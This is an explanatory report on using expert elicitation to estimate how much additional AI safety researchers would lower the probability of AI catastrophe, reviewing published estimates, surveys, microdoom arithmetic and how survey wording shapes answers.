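# Asking experts how much added researchers would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe

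## What is being asked, and why it must be judged and not measured

AI safety research is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying how they work inside, and non-technical work on policy and governance. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it, and a small but growing number of people make a career of it. A foundation with money for one more salary could spend it on malaria nets or pandemic preparedness instead, and a graduate considering the field could choose another career. To compare their options, both want to know how much one more safety researcher would lower the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

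Nobody can look up the answer, so every figure in circulation depends at some point on a person's judgment. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting such judgments, as numbers with their uncertainty, from people who know the subject when data are missing.

### The quantity

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, caused by AI, though definitions vary. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines the popular shorthand "p(doom)" as a person's best guess at the probability of such an event, and notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. The guesses also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, rates it well below the chance of a nuclear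 holocaust.

A funder needs to know how far that probability falls when the field grows, and this takes two numbers. The baseline risk is the probability of AI catastrophe if the safety field grows as people now expect, with no extra researchers. It already allows for all the safety work that will happen anyway. The relative reduction is the share of the baseline risk that the extra researchers remove. Multiplying the two gives the absolute reduction, which is the fall in the probability itself:

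absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

Suppose the baseline risk is 25% and doubling the field would remove 4% of it. The risk then falls by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, or one percentage point, to 24%. A reader could easily mistake this 4% reduction for a drop of four percentage points, to 21%.

Percentage points are an awkwardly large unit for the effect of one person's career, so some writers use microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so one percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. With about eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom of human extinction saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. People who disagree about how much the far future is worth can still use microdooms to compare estimates of how much a piece of work reduces the risk.

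Working out the effect per person from the effect of the whole field requires knowing the field's size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. If another 1,100 people would reduce the risk from 25% to 24%, each would contribute about nine microdooms on average. The count relies on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and it may be low. One reader inferred from the upward revisions of earlier years that the true technical figure could be 50 to 100% higher, which would lower the average to six or seven microdooms. If returns diminish as the field grows, the marginal researcher, meaning one person added to the current field, probably achieves more than this average. Converting between the average and marginal figures requires a formula with its own assumptions.

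The table keeps the 4% fixed and varies only the baseline.

| Baseline risk | Risk after a doubling | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Microdooms | Average per added researcher (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.04 | 400 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 9.6% | 0.4 | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 24% | 1 | 10,000 | 9.1 |

Two people can agree on the relative reduction in risk that research would bring and still differ by a factor of 25 on what a career is worth, because they disagree about the baseline risk. Asking for the baseline and the relative reduction separately shows where they disagree. The two numbers are not fully independent, though. Someone may put the baseline close to certainty because they expect no realistic amount of research to help, and they would then also give a very small relative reduction.

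The relative reduction can also be negative. Some people in the field believe that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. Anyone who expects this to continue could reasonably answer that a larger field would raise the risk.

### Why nobody can measure it

A drug trial can measure a drug's effect by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't, but no such trial can measure how much added safety researchers would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. The catastrophe would happen at most once, and there is no second world with a larger safety field to compare with this one. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that outcome would have been almost as likely at a risk of 25% as at 24%.

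Even if an experimenter could rerun history, measuring the effect would take too many runs to be much use. The usual statistical standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By that standard, telling a 25% risk from a 24% risk would take about 29,000 histories with the present field and as many again with the doubled one. Detecting the effect of a single researcher who averts nine microdooms would take about 36 billion histories in each group.

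The field's past growth does not show how much added researchers reduce the risk either. The same author estimates that the field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, although part of the increase may come from a longer list of organisations. Nobody observed the risk in either year; people only had opinions about it. AI systems also became much more capable over the same period, so even a clear shift in opinion would be hard to attribute to the added researchers. Some more immediate effects can be measured, such as how often a model misbehaves in a test before and after a new safety technique, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from those results takes another judgment.

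An expert's probability of AI catastrophe expresses a degree of belief. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) distinguish probabilities that people can interpret as relative frequencies, such as the share of pumps that fail in a year, from probabilities of unique events, which can only be read as degrees of belief. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes such a probability as a statement of one person's belief, given all the evidence that person has. In his account, these beliefs must still obey the laws of probability, and they should converge on the observed frequency where there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events. AI catastrophe will not be a repeated event, so there will be no observed frequency for experts' beliefs to converge on.

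### What expert elicitation is

People in other fields have also had to put numbers on things they could not observe, and they have developed procedures for doing so. Expert elicitation grew out of decision theory in the 1950s, and analysts in government and industry have used formal versions since the early 1970s. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), by staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists the minimum requirements for an expert elicitation. The problem needs an unambiguous definition. The organisers follow a formal protocol to keep the exercise consistent and limit known biases, and they give the experts a summary of the relevant evidence. Someone, typically an independent interviewer, then elicits each expert's judgment as a number or a probability distribution.

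Experts need to give numbers because words like "likely" mean different things to different people. When members of a senior EPA advisory committee put figures on "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could cover varied by a factor of about 10,000, according to Morgan.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the method longer than any other US federal agency. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that operating records provide little data on them. NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, lists uses including severe-accident risk, the frequency of accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant, earthquake hazard, and the probability of volcanic events at a nuclear waste repository. In climate science, Morgan and his collaborators have asked specialists how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide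 doubled, and how likely the Atlantic's overturning circulation is to collapse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report applications to ice sheets and to the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where one form of elicitation was a key aid to decisions from 1995 to 2018.

Energy research comes closest to the AI question, because its experts also judge what research will achieve. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five technologies, including nuclear, solar and carbon capture. *Elicitation results for large-scale Gen* uses three elicitations about nuclear power in the United States and Europe to assess how government research spending affects the costs experts expect. Unlike judgments of AI risk, these cost estimates can be checked against actual prices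 in 2030.

The EPA has also used the method to estimate prevented harm. It asked twelve experts how strongly fine particles in the air affect mortality and calculated from each answer how many early deaths a tighter air-quality standard would prevent in 2020. The central results ranged from about 1,200 to 12,700, a tenfold difference, even though the experts had large epidemiological studies to draw on. Experts on AI catastrophe have no comparable studies, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely.

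An elicitation differs from an opinion poll. A pollster wants a sample that represents the population. Most elicitations, according to Morgan, aim to learn the range of responsible judgments across a field, so organisers look for experts who between them cover all its major perspectives. Panels are small. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* gives a figure of around ten carefully selected experts for science and engineering, and Hanea and colleagues report that current advice is to use between four and ten. If three of ten panel members hold a view, it does not follow that 30% of the field holds it. The experts also work through shared evidence and give their reasons, which poll respondents rarely do. A p(doom) that an executive offers in an interview meets almost none of these conditions.

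Whether the method suits AI risk is debatable. Morgan warns that a person can know a great deal about a topic and still have no basis for predicting it, and that this doubt is greater for outcomes that depend on how people and societies behave than for well-tested science. The effect of added safety researchers depends on what AI companies do with their findings and how governments respond, so the doubt applies strongly here. The question may also not be well posed. The EPA's test is whether an all-knowing being could answer a question without asking for clarification. Such a being could tell us whether an AI catastrophe will occur, but to give the relative reduction it would also need to know what would happen if there were more researchers than there will actually be. In 2003 comments on US regulatory policy, the American Bar Association objected that eliciting probabilities where the underlying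 science is too uncertain risks a false sense of precision.

Defenders of the method answer that decisions have to be made now. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options for bringing scientific knowledge together when policy has to come before conclusive evidence. A foundation setting its budget is in the same position. Even if it declines to name a number, it still divides its money between AI safety and malaria nets, and that division makes sense only if the number falls within some range. This is a good argument for asking experts, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. NRC staff describe elicitation as evaluating and integrating existing knowledge, which does not necessarily create new knowledge. A well-run exercise on AI risk can therefore show what informed people believe and how much they disagree,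 but their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

### Two forms of the question

People usually ask about the value of added researchers in one of two ways. In the doubling question, they ask by what share the baseline risk would fall if the safety field, or its total effort, doubled. In the one-person question, they ask how much the risk would fall if one researcher joined the field as it is.

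The funder and the graduate want the answer to the one-person question, but most people find the doubling question easier. Its answers tend to be ordinary percentages, while the one-person question requires choosing between figures such as one in a million and one in ten million. Those feel much the same to almost everybody, even though the first makes a career ten times as valuable as the second. A doubled field is also easier to picture, because one can ask which neglected problems would get a team and whether good supervisors would run short. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author built a 2015 online calculator around a doubling because they considered its inputs more approachable than the chance that one career averts a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the doubling question must then convert the answer for the field into one for an individual.

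Four difficulties affect both forms. People have little feel for very small probabilities, and may write "one in a million" when they mean only "hardly any". Seeing a number beforehand pulls respondents' answers towards it, which is known as anchoring. Who is asked can largely determine the result, since many people who work on AI safety chose the work because they think it helps. Well-informed people can also give answers that differ by several orders of magnitude, and the result may then depend more on the method of averaging than on what a typical respondent said.

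## The estimates published so far and where each came from

Since 2015, a few people have published estimates of how much safety work lowers the risk from AI. Few of them answered exactly the doubling question or the one-person question, and several gave their figure in passing. Much of the discussion took place on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong is a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

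### The 2015 calculator

Cotton-Barratt's calculator grew out of a conversation in which his co-author admitted having no good way to estimate the probability that joining the safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt had used a rough method in an article on spreading risk reduction over time but had never spelled it out. The two turned it into an interactive tool on the website of the Global Priorities Project, a research group connected with effective altruism.

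A user of the tool estimates the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that will be done. The user also estimates how large the safety research community will be by the time the risky systems arrive, and what share of the bad scenarios a community twice that size would avert. The tool uses these estimates to calculate the chance that one extra career averts a catastrophe.

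The two authors did not publish their own estimate. They invited readers to post estimates with reasons, and expected the tool's results to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested that someone whose safety career has much less than a one in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe can probably do more good in another way. They reasoned that fewer than 10 billion people are alive and together seem to have a lot of influence over the future, so each person's share of that influence is roughly one in 10 billion. All the per-person estimates below are far above this threshold.

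One reader complained that the tool had replaced one confusing question with two, since the total risk and the effect of a doubling were both still unknown. Another participant found it much easier to intuit a reasonable range for those two numbers than for the original one. The first reader accepted this, but did not expect to be good at estimating either. Splitting the question makes it more definite without adding any data.

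Another reader objected to using the field's eventual size. The reader argued that work done now is worth more per person than work done at the end, because some research has to happen in sequence and late arrivals cannot speed it up. The reply was that the error is probably less than a factor of ten, since anything that enlarges the eventual field probably also enlarges it in the years before. The eventual size is also hard to forecast, and *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* warns that a count of today's researchers probably understates how many people will work on the problem.

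### Christiano's interview

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the earliest numerical estimate of the effect in this record during an interview on 13 August 2019, which the research group AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. The interviewers had asked him more broadly whether it is valuable for people to put significant effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI.

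Christiano based the value of alignment work on how much of the future's expected value we lose by failing to align AI, and on how much more work would reduce that loss. By alignment he meant building AI that tries to do what its makers want. He put the loss at 10%, and thought it might fall to 5% if many more people understood the problem, with a good theoretical picture of it and better information about whether it was real. Because few people worked on the problem, he thought one more person could "easily do a thousandth of that 5% change", or one in 20,000, which is equivalent to 50 microdooms.

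Later in the interview he described the same effect as a thousand full-time people halving the risk over 20 years. That is 20,000 researcher-years for a reduction of five percentage points, or 2.5 microdooms per researcher-year. His "marginal person" is therefore an average member of a thousand-person effort. If returns diminish, the last people to join would achieve less than that average.

He expected so much from a thousand people mainly because almost nobody was working on the problem. He also thought that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, and that many technical problems look very hard until about ten years of effort solves them. He therefore considered the lack of a solution so far only weak evidence that alignment is very hard. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance. These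 are reasons to think research could help, but none of them supports 5% in particular as the remaining loss.

Christiano called his numbers "very made up" and told the interviewers that they would get different ones if they asked again. He said that he sometimes anchors on figures he has given before, and that his views vary more from day to day than they really change. More than seven years ago, AI Impacts recorded a quick guess by a well-informed person who expected evidence from more powerful AI systems to change his mind.

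The 10% is also hard to reuse as a baseline risk. It covers only failures of alignment, which Christiano described as narrower than most of what people worry about. It also measures lost expected value rather than the probability of catastrophe, a difference that readers argued about in the comments on a newsletter summarising the interview. One of Christiano's reasons for a low figure was that only a few things can each destroy 10% of the future's value, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing. One reader did not see why the future couldn't be that bleak.

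The defence was that if some possible worlds face a hundred such dangers and others face hardly any, nearly all the expected value lies in the safer worlds, so it makes sense to act as if we live in one of them. A critic accepted this as a guide to decisions but not as evidence about the odds, and compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. The only outcomes worth planning for may be those in which a net catches you, but you will still almost certainly die. On this reading, anyone who puts Christiano's 10% into the formula for absolute reduction is treating a guide to decisions as an estimate of the actual odds.

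### Shah's figures with and without extra effort

Rohin Shah, who writes that newsletter, is a safety researcher whom AI Impacts also interviewed. In his summary, he changed Christiano's "bunch of people" to a concerted effort by longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the long-run future. In his own estimate, Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90% if longtermists did nothing more, which leaves a risk of around 10%.

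In a later discussion, Shah also gave an estimate that included the work he expected longtermists to do. He had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI capabilities jump suddenly, so he added about five percentage points to his estimate of the risk without longtermist effort and about four to his estimate of the overall risk. A reader calculated that the overall estimate had risen from about 5% to about 9%, and Shah did not dispute this.

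| | Risk without further longtermist effort | Risk with the effort he expected | Implied relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| After the revision | 15% | 9% | 40% |

The 50% compares all the future work of longtermists with none of it, so it is not the effect of a doubling. The baseline risk already allows for expected work, so Shah's baseline is the 5% or 9%, and a funder needs to know how much further additional people would reduce it. He seems to have expected much less from additional people. Asked about diminishing returns, he replied that he was assuming a large increase in longtermist effort anyway, that this increase probably wouldn't lead everyone else to do much more, and that further research would then achieve less and less.

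Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected warning signs that ordinary machine learning researchers would notice and act on, since nobody wants to build AI that doesn't do what they want. The more of the problem those researchers would solve anyway, the less dedicated safety researchers can reduce the risk.

All four people in Rohin Shah's summary were optimistic that AI safety would be solved by default, so they don't represent the whole field. They still disagreed about the value of more research. The economist Robin Hanson thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people pay attention to the problem. He expected most effort to be wasted until there was a concrete design to work on, and worried that the thousands of "fans" of AI safety would discredit it by predicting a catastrophe that didn't happen. On that view, the relative reduction in risk from doubling the field in 2019 would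 have been close to zero, and possibly negative.

### The 5–10% comment

The number that later writers used comes from a 2022 discussion. Jordan Taylor, a PhD student who wrote algorithms for simulating quantum systems and hoped to get into AI safety, had posted a table on the EA Forum showing the expected value of a safety career under different opinions. Taylor wanted to find out how far his or her own opinions would have to change before the career stopped looking extremely valuable. Taylor found that they would have to change a great deal, although much of the value in the later columns came from counting very large numbers of future people.

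Taylor estimated the chance that the whole alignment community would avert a disaster and divided it by the number of people expected in the field. A commenter objected to the column that put this chance at 10%, pointing out that the division gives the average effect per person, which overstates the marginal effect. If 1,000 people have a given chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, removes a fixed share of the risk over some range.

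The 5–10% figure appears in the comment's last sentence, where the commenter wrote that Taylor's results might be similar but a bit smaller "if we thought" that a further doubling of cumulative effort would bring a relative reduction of 5–10%. The figure is a plausible assumption, and the commenter did not give evidence for it or call it a best estimate.

Taylor accepted the point about marginal effects and added a correction to the spreadsheet, based on a new question about what would happen if the alignment community were half its size. Another reader doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve and argued that returns might even increase for a while. For example, a brilliant researcher such as Chris Olah, known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, probably cannot make AI safe alone, but an organisation like Anthropic might. A fixed percentage reduction per doubling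 rules out this kind of critical mass. At 5–10% per doubling, a field 128 times as large, which is seven doublings, would remove between 30% and 52% of the risk.

### A thousandfold increase in effort

A much lower figure came from a 2023 argument about responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies commit to halting development if their models become dangerous before adequate safeguards exist. A proponent had argued that very good policies, backed by regulation and international coordination, could cut the risk tenfold. A sceptical reader guessed a factor of about 1.15, a relative reduction of 13%. The sceptic raised this to about 1.25, or 20%, after a third participant listed fields such as nuclear power and medicines where regulation may have cut harm by a factor of ten or more.

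Part of the disagreement was about effort. The proponent thought that if safety concerns had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years, high effort on the problem could be about a thousand times greater than low effort. The sceptic doubted that this would have much more than a 5% chance of changing the outcome. The proponent strongly disagreed, expecting more from so much extra effort and a pause of many years.

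The sceptic then edited the comment to say that they had mixed up two intuitions when giving the 5% figure: that the people concerned about AI risk would struggle to change the outcome much, and that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 5% of the risk. After separating the two, the sceptic said that about 20% seemed reasonable for the increase in effort, though they had not thought much about exact numbers.

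A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the sceptic's answers can be compared with the 2022 comment if each doubling removes the same share of the risk.

| Source | Relative reduction from a thousandfold increase | Relative reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's first answer, 2023 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Sceptic's revised answer, 2023 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Low end of the 2022 comment | 40% | 5% |
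| High end of the 2022 comment | 65% | 10% |

The highest of these estimates is about 20 times the lowest. The sceptic might have given a different number for a single doubling from the field's present size, where returns could be higher than after the ninth doubling. Even so, someone who believes that ten doublings would remove 20% of the risk cannot also believe that each would remove 5%.

The sceptic said they disagreed most about the effect of so much extra effort, and asked more than once whether anyone knew of an analysis of how difficult alignment is likely to be. They thought removing 5% of the risk would be a huge achievement, at or above the 80th percentile of what the whole AI risk community might manage.

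### How the comment became a default setting

In April 2026, Hazem Hassan used the 2022 comment as an input to a career calculator in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, to estimate the value of one more early-career safety researcher. He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania choosing between working on AI safety and becoming an entrepreneur and donating large sums. The only earlier attempt he had found was Taylor's. He compared the result with donations to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500.

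Hazem's calculator needed a figure for how much safety research helps, which he called the input he was least sure of and noted that nobody had measured. The only framework he found assumed a fixed reduction per doubling of cumulative effort. He wrote that "one EA Forum commenter" had suggested 5–10%, cited the comments on Taylor's post, and set the default to 5%. The commenter had stated the figure with an "if", which Hazem left out of the calculator. Users see 5% among the spreadsheet's sourced options and could easily mistake it for a finding.

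The rest of the default calculation runs roughly as follows:

- The student graduates in 2029 and has about 3.6 working years before AI reaches the level at which, in Hazem's view, a safety career no longer matters.
- Junior researchers produce less than the field's average, so these years count as 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years, out of a field total of about 15,000.
- The baseline risk is 0.75%.
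- Someone equally good might have taken the job, so only 30% of the effect counts.
- About 90 billion people are at stake, which includes future generations, discounted for the chance that something else ends humanity first.

At 5% per doubling, adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 removes about 0.0008% of the baseline risk. After the 30% adjustment, the absolute reduction is about 0.02 microdooms, or one in 50 million. Across 90 billion people, this would save about 1,700 lives, worth roughly $7 million at $4,000 each. Hazem reported $13.6 million, about twice as much, so he presumably calculated some step differently in his spreadsheet. He concluded that a student would have to give GiveWell's charities about $5 million a year to do as much good.

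He regarded his inputs as very conservative, and also tried a "very-skeptical" 3% per doubling. But the 2023 sceptic's revised answer implies 2.2%, and the first answer implies 0.5%. Using 0.5% would cut the result to a tenth. Hazem also described the choice of percentage as deciding whether the field lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points, but a fall of 3 points is impossible from a baseline of 0.75%.

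The quantity being doubled also changed. The 2022 comment and Hazem's post were both about cumulative effort, but in a reply to a reader on the day he published the post, Hazem summarised the assumption as 7% per doubling of staff. If the field hired another 1,100 people tomorrow, its staff would double at once, but the new hires would need nearly 14 years to add 15,000 researcher-years.

A bigger problem was the baseline of 0.75%, which Hazem had attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its published figure, from 2022, was 25%, and that 0.75% was below the group's lowest individual forecast. The post also cited a Samotsvety forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, which it dated to January 2026 instead of January 2023. Hazem could not say where the 0.75% had come from. He had used an AI model, Claude, to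 find sources and had probably not checked the number.

Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the risk reduction by 33, to about 0.6 microdooms per career. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs were about right and that the corrected baseline strengthened the case for safety work. But Hazem added a notice that other numbers were probably wrong too, and said he could endorse the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Nobody in the discussion questioned where the 5% had come from.

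Several readers questioned whether the effect was positive at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, replied that this was the whole difficulty, because even worthless research does harm by using up attention. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that a doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which averages out to a reduction of 8%. Another reader pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. For a small project on AI misalignment, its default settings give a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good, so the project has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

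### Other guesses, and the missing survey

Other forum writers have chosen their own inputs. One spent a couple of hours estimating what an hour of safety work is worth. The writer's low estimate was a 1% chance that the whole field would lower the risk by 1% over 20 years, and the middle estimate was a 50% chance that it would lower the risk by 5% over five years. The writer multiplied these figures by the years of life at stake without including a baseline risk, which either treats 5% as five percentage points or assumes that extinction is certain unless researchers prevent it. The results ranged from about one life saved per year of work to one life every five minutes.

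In a separate discussion of what it would cost to reduce AI risk, a writer put the chance of finding a workable solution now at one in 10,000 and assumed that such a solution would remove 1% of the risk. While correcting an arithmetic error, the writer raised the 1% to 10% and decided that one in 1,000 was about as plausible as one in 10,000. Together, these changes make the answer 100 times larger. A reader objected that the estimate combined a 94% chance that everything would be fine by default with a tiny chance of solving the problem otherwise, when few problems are either trivial or almost impossible.

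No formal survey appears to have asked a sample of researchers the doubling question or the one-person question. A two-question survey in 2021 came closest, but it asked how likely a bad outcome was, not how much additional researchers would reduce that likelihood. Large studies have estimated the baseline risk. Hazem drew on a forecasting tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and 80 domain experts put it at 3%. He also cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was about 9%.

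An estimate of the absolute reduction is no more reliable than the weaker of its two inputs. The evidence for the relative reduction is a handful of individual guesses by people who already took part in discussions of AI risk. The guesses are not all independent, since Hazem's default repeats the estimate from the 2022 comment. None of them came from a formal expert elicitation. The table lists the main ones by date.

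| Source | Question answered | Answer | Kind of source | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Project tool, 2015 | What share of bad scenarios would a doubled safety community avert? | None; users enter their own | Online calculator | None; the authors expected results within a few orders of magnitude |
| Christiano, in AI Impacts, 2019 | How much of the expected value lost to misaligned AI could a much larger effort save? | Half (10% to 5%); one in 20,000 per person | Interview | Neglect of the problem, and how similar problems get solved; numbers "very made up" |
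| Rohin Shah, 2019 interview and later comments | How high is the risk with and without further longtermist effort? | 10% without and 5% with; later 15% and 9% | Interview and forum discussion | Expected warning signs and a response from ordinary AI researchers |
| Taylor, 2022 | What is the chance that the alignment community averts a disaster that would otherwise happen? | 10% in one column, shared among everyone in the field | Forum post with spreadsheet | Own judgment, varied to test the conclusion |
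| Comment on Taylor's post, 2022 | What would a further doubling of cumulative effort have to achieve for Taylor's results to roughly hold? | 5–10% relative reduction | Aside in a forum comment | None |
| Sceptic of responsible scaling policies, 2023 | How much of the risk would a thousandfold increase in effort remove? | About 5%, then about 20% | Forum argument | Intuition about how hard alignment is |
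| Hazem, 2026 | What does one early-career researcher achieve? | Default of 5% per doubling; about 0.02 microdooms per career, or 0.6 with the corrected baseline | Forum post with calculator | The 2022 comment |

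## Writing the question so that everyone answers the same one

Some of the disagreement among published estimates comes from people answering different questions. Shah compared a world with further longtermist effort to a world without it, Christiano imagined a thousand people working for 20 years, and Hazem switched between cumulative effort and staff. A survey can avoid this only by specifying every choice that changes the answer. This is hard to do, as people interpreted even the survey that came closest to asking what safety research achieves differently, despite its carefully written notes.

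### The 2021 survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to their colleagues. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

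The first question was how likely the future is to be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The second was the same, except that the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The mean answer was about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were about 20% and 30%. Many respondents added that their numbers were unstable.

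To clarify how much research is "enough", a note explained that respondents should compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety. The example was 10,000 top researchers, running as digital copies of human minds, who work together for 200 years of their own time before anyone builds human-level AI.

Before publishing the results, Bensinger posted the questions online so readers could predict the answers. One reader wrote that the note had completely changed their interpretation of the question and their answer, and settled on 50%. Another, who had first thought the question was whether a lack of research would be the main reason for a bad outcome, went from 2.5% to 4%. This reader also doubted that the imagined world made sense, because the 10,000 researchers would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and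 would start doing moral philosophy and governance under another name.

Survey respondents also interpreted the question differently. One, who answered 50%, pictured research going "much better" than now, not an ideal effort. Another answered 15%, assuming the researchers hand a blueprint to AI developers, who may ignore it, but would have said about 30% if the researchers built the AI themselves. A third, who answered 68%, counted cases where some people do enough research but others fail to apply it. The 30% mean therefore averages answers to several questions. It also depends heavily on who replied, since respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 70% and those who named another employer averaged about 19%.

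Even if everyone had followed the note, the answers would not give the effect of a doubling. Write R for the risk with the research we now expect, and R\* for the risk after the imagined effort. The first question asks roughly for R − R\*. If doubling the field leaves the risk at R₂, and more research never makes things worse, then R₂ lies somewhere between R and R\*, so

R − R₂ ≤ R − R\*

A respondent who answers 20% thinks more technical research could remove at most 20 percentage points of risk. The imagined effort is two million researcher-years, over 130 times the total in Hazem's calculator, or about seven doublings. Two people could both answer 20% even if one expects most of the gain from the first doubling and the other expects almost none until the field is 50 times larger.

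The ceiling also applies only to technical work. One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because they thought technical research was necessary but avoiding disaster would take a much broader effort. The survey did not ask about governance researchers, who might remove some of the remaining risk.

### Which catastrophe, and by when

People interpreted Bensinger's phrase "drastically less" differently. One respondent could not tell whether it covered a wonderful future that could have been even better or only the destruction of the world, and gave an answer between the two. Readers later argued about the threshold. Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while others reserved the term for losing most of it. He had left the phrase vague because he thought many AI disasters would be so extreme that the threshold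 hardly mattered. But for someone who expects moderately bad outcomes to be common, the threshold could change the baseline severalfold.

Answers also depend on the deadline. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes an August 2020 survey that was sent to 135 safety and governance researchers and drew 75 replies. One of the organisers later gave some of the results in a forum comment. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% with no time limit and 12% for the next 50 years, and the medians were 10% and 5%. If added researchers reduced the risk by 4% in relative terms, the median respondent's absolute reduction would be 0.4 percentage points with no time limit and 0.2 with the 50-year limit.

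The relative reduction may also change with the deadline. People who join the field now have little time to influence systems that arrive in three years. Their effect on the risk of a catastrophe in 2090 may also be small, because the field might have grown enormously by then anyway.

The question should also state which causes of catastrophe count. The 2020 survey included deliberate misuse of AI, and futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential because it uses AI badly. Its question was broader than Bensinger's second question and so should have produced higher answers, but the mean answer was 23%, compared with 40% in his survey. The organiser thought the difference probably came from a mixture of wording, chance, MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's respondents, and their knowledge of his pessimistic views. Nobody can separate these effects, because the surveys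 differed in both wording and respondents. To measure the effect of wording alone, an organiser would have to give different versions to randomly chosen halves of one panel.

### Whether the baseline includes future safety work

"The risk from AI" can mean the risk after all the safety work still to come, or the risk if that work never happens. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives very different estimates for the two. He starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes that humanity will put significant effort into reducing the risk. For a superintelligent AI built in 2022, with only the alignment research then available, McAleese guesses 50%. With no alignment research at all, he thinks the risk might be 90% or higher.

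A 4% relative reduction lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points from the first of these baselines, 2 from the second and 3.6 from the third. A funder deciding whether to add researchers needs an estimate that starts from the first. Respondents who start from the third may also credit the added researchers with gains that the existing field would make anyway.

One question in the 2020 survey is a useful model. It asked how large the risk would be if longtermists, effective altruists and members of the rationalist community put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. It also ruled out other important differences, such as changed beliefs about how serious the problem is. Without that condition, a respondent could reason that if all these people stopped, they must have learned that AI was safe. If asked about a doubling of the field, a respondent could instead infer that people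 had learned AI was dangerous, perhaps from a frightening accident. Such an accident would probably make governments and companies more careful too, and the respondent may attribute their caution to the added researchers. The question should therefore give a cause for the growth that reveals nothing about AI, such as an unexpected bequest.

### What doubles, and how fast

The 2015 calculator doubled the field's eventual size, the 2022 comment doubled cumulative effort, and a casual reader would probably think of doubling today's headcount. These doublings can add very different amounts of research. Suppose the field has done 4,000 researcher-years of work so far, has 1,100 people now, grows by 20% a year and has seven years before dangerous systems arrive. It will have about 3,300 people in the seventh year and do about 14,200 researcher-years of work over the seven years.

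| What the question doubles | Extra researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Headcount in the seventh year only | 3,300 |
| Today's headcount, with the added group staying at 1,100 | 7,700 |
| Headcount in every year | 14,200 |
| All work, past and future | 18,200 |

The largest figure is more than five times the smallest. The phrase "a further doubling of cumulative effort" can also mean doubling the 4,000 researcher-years done so far, which the field would do in three years without any added researchers.

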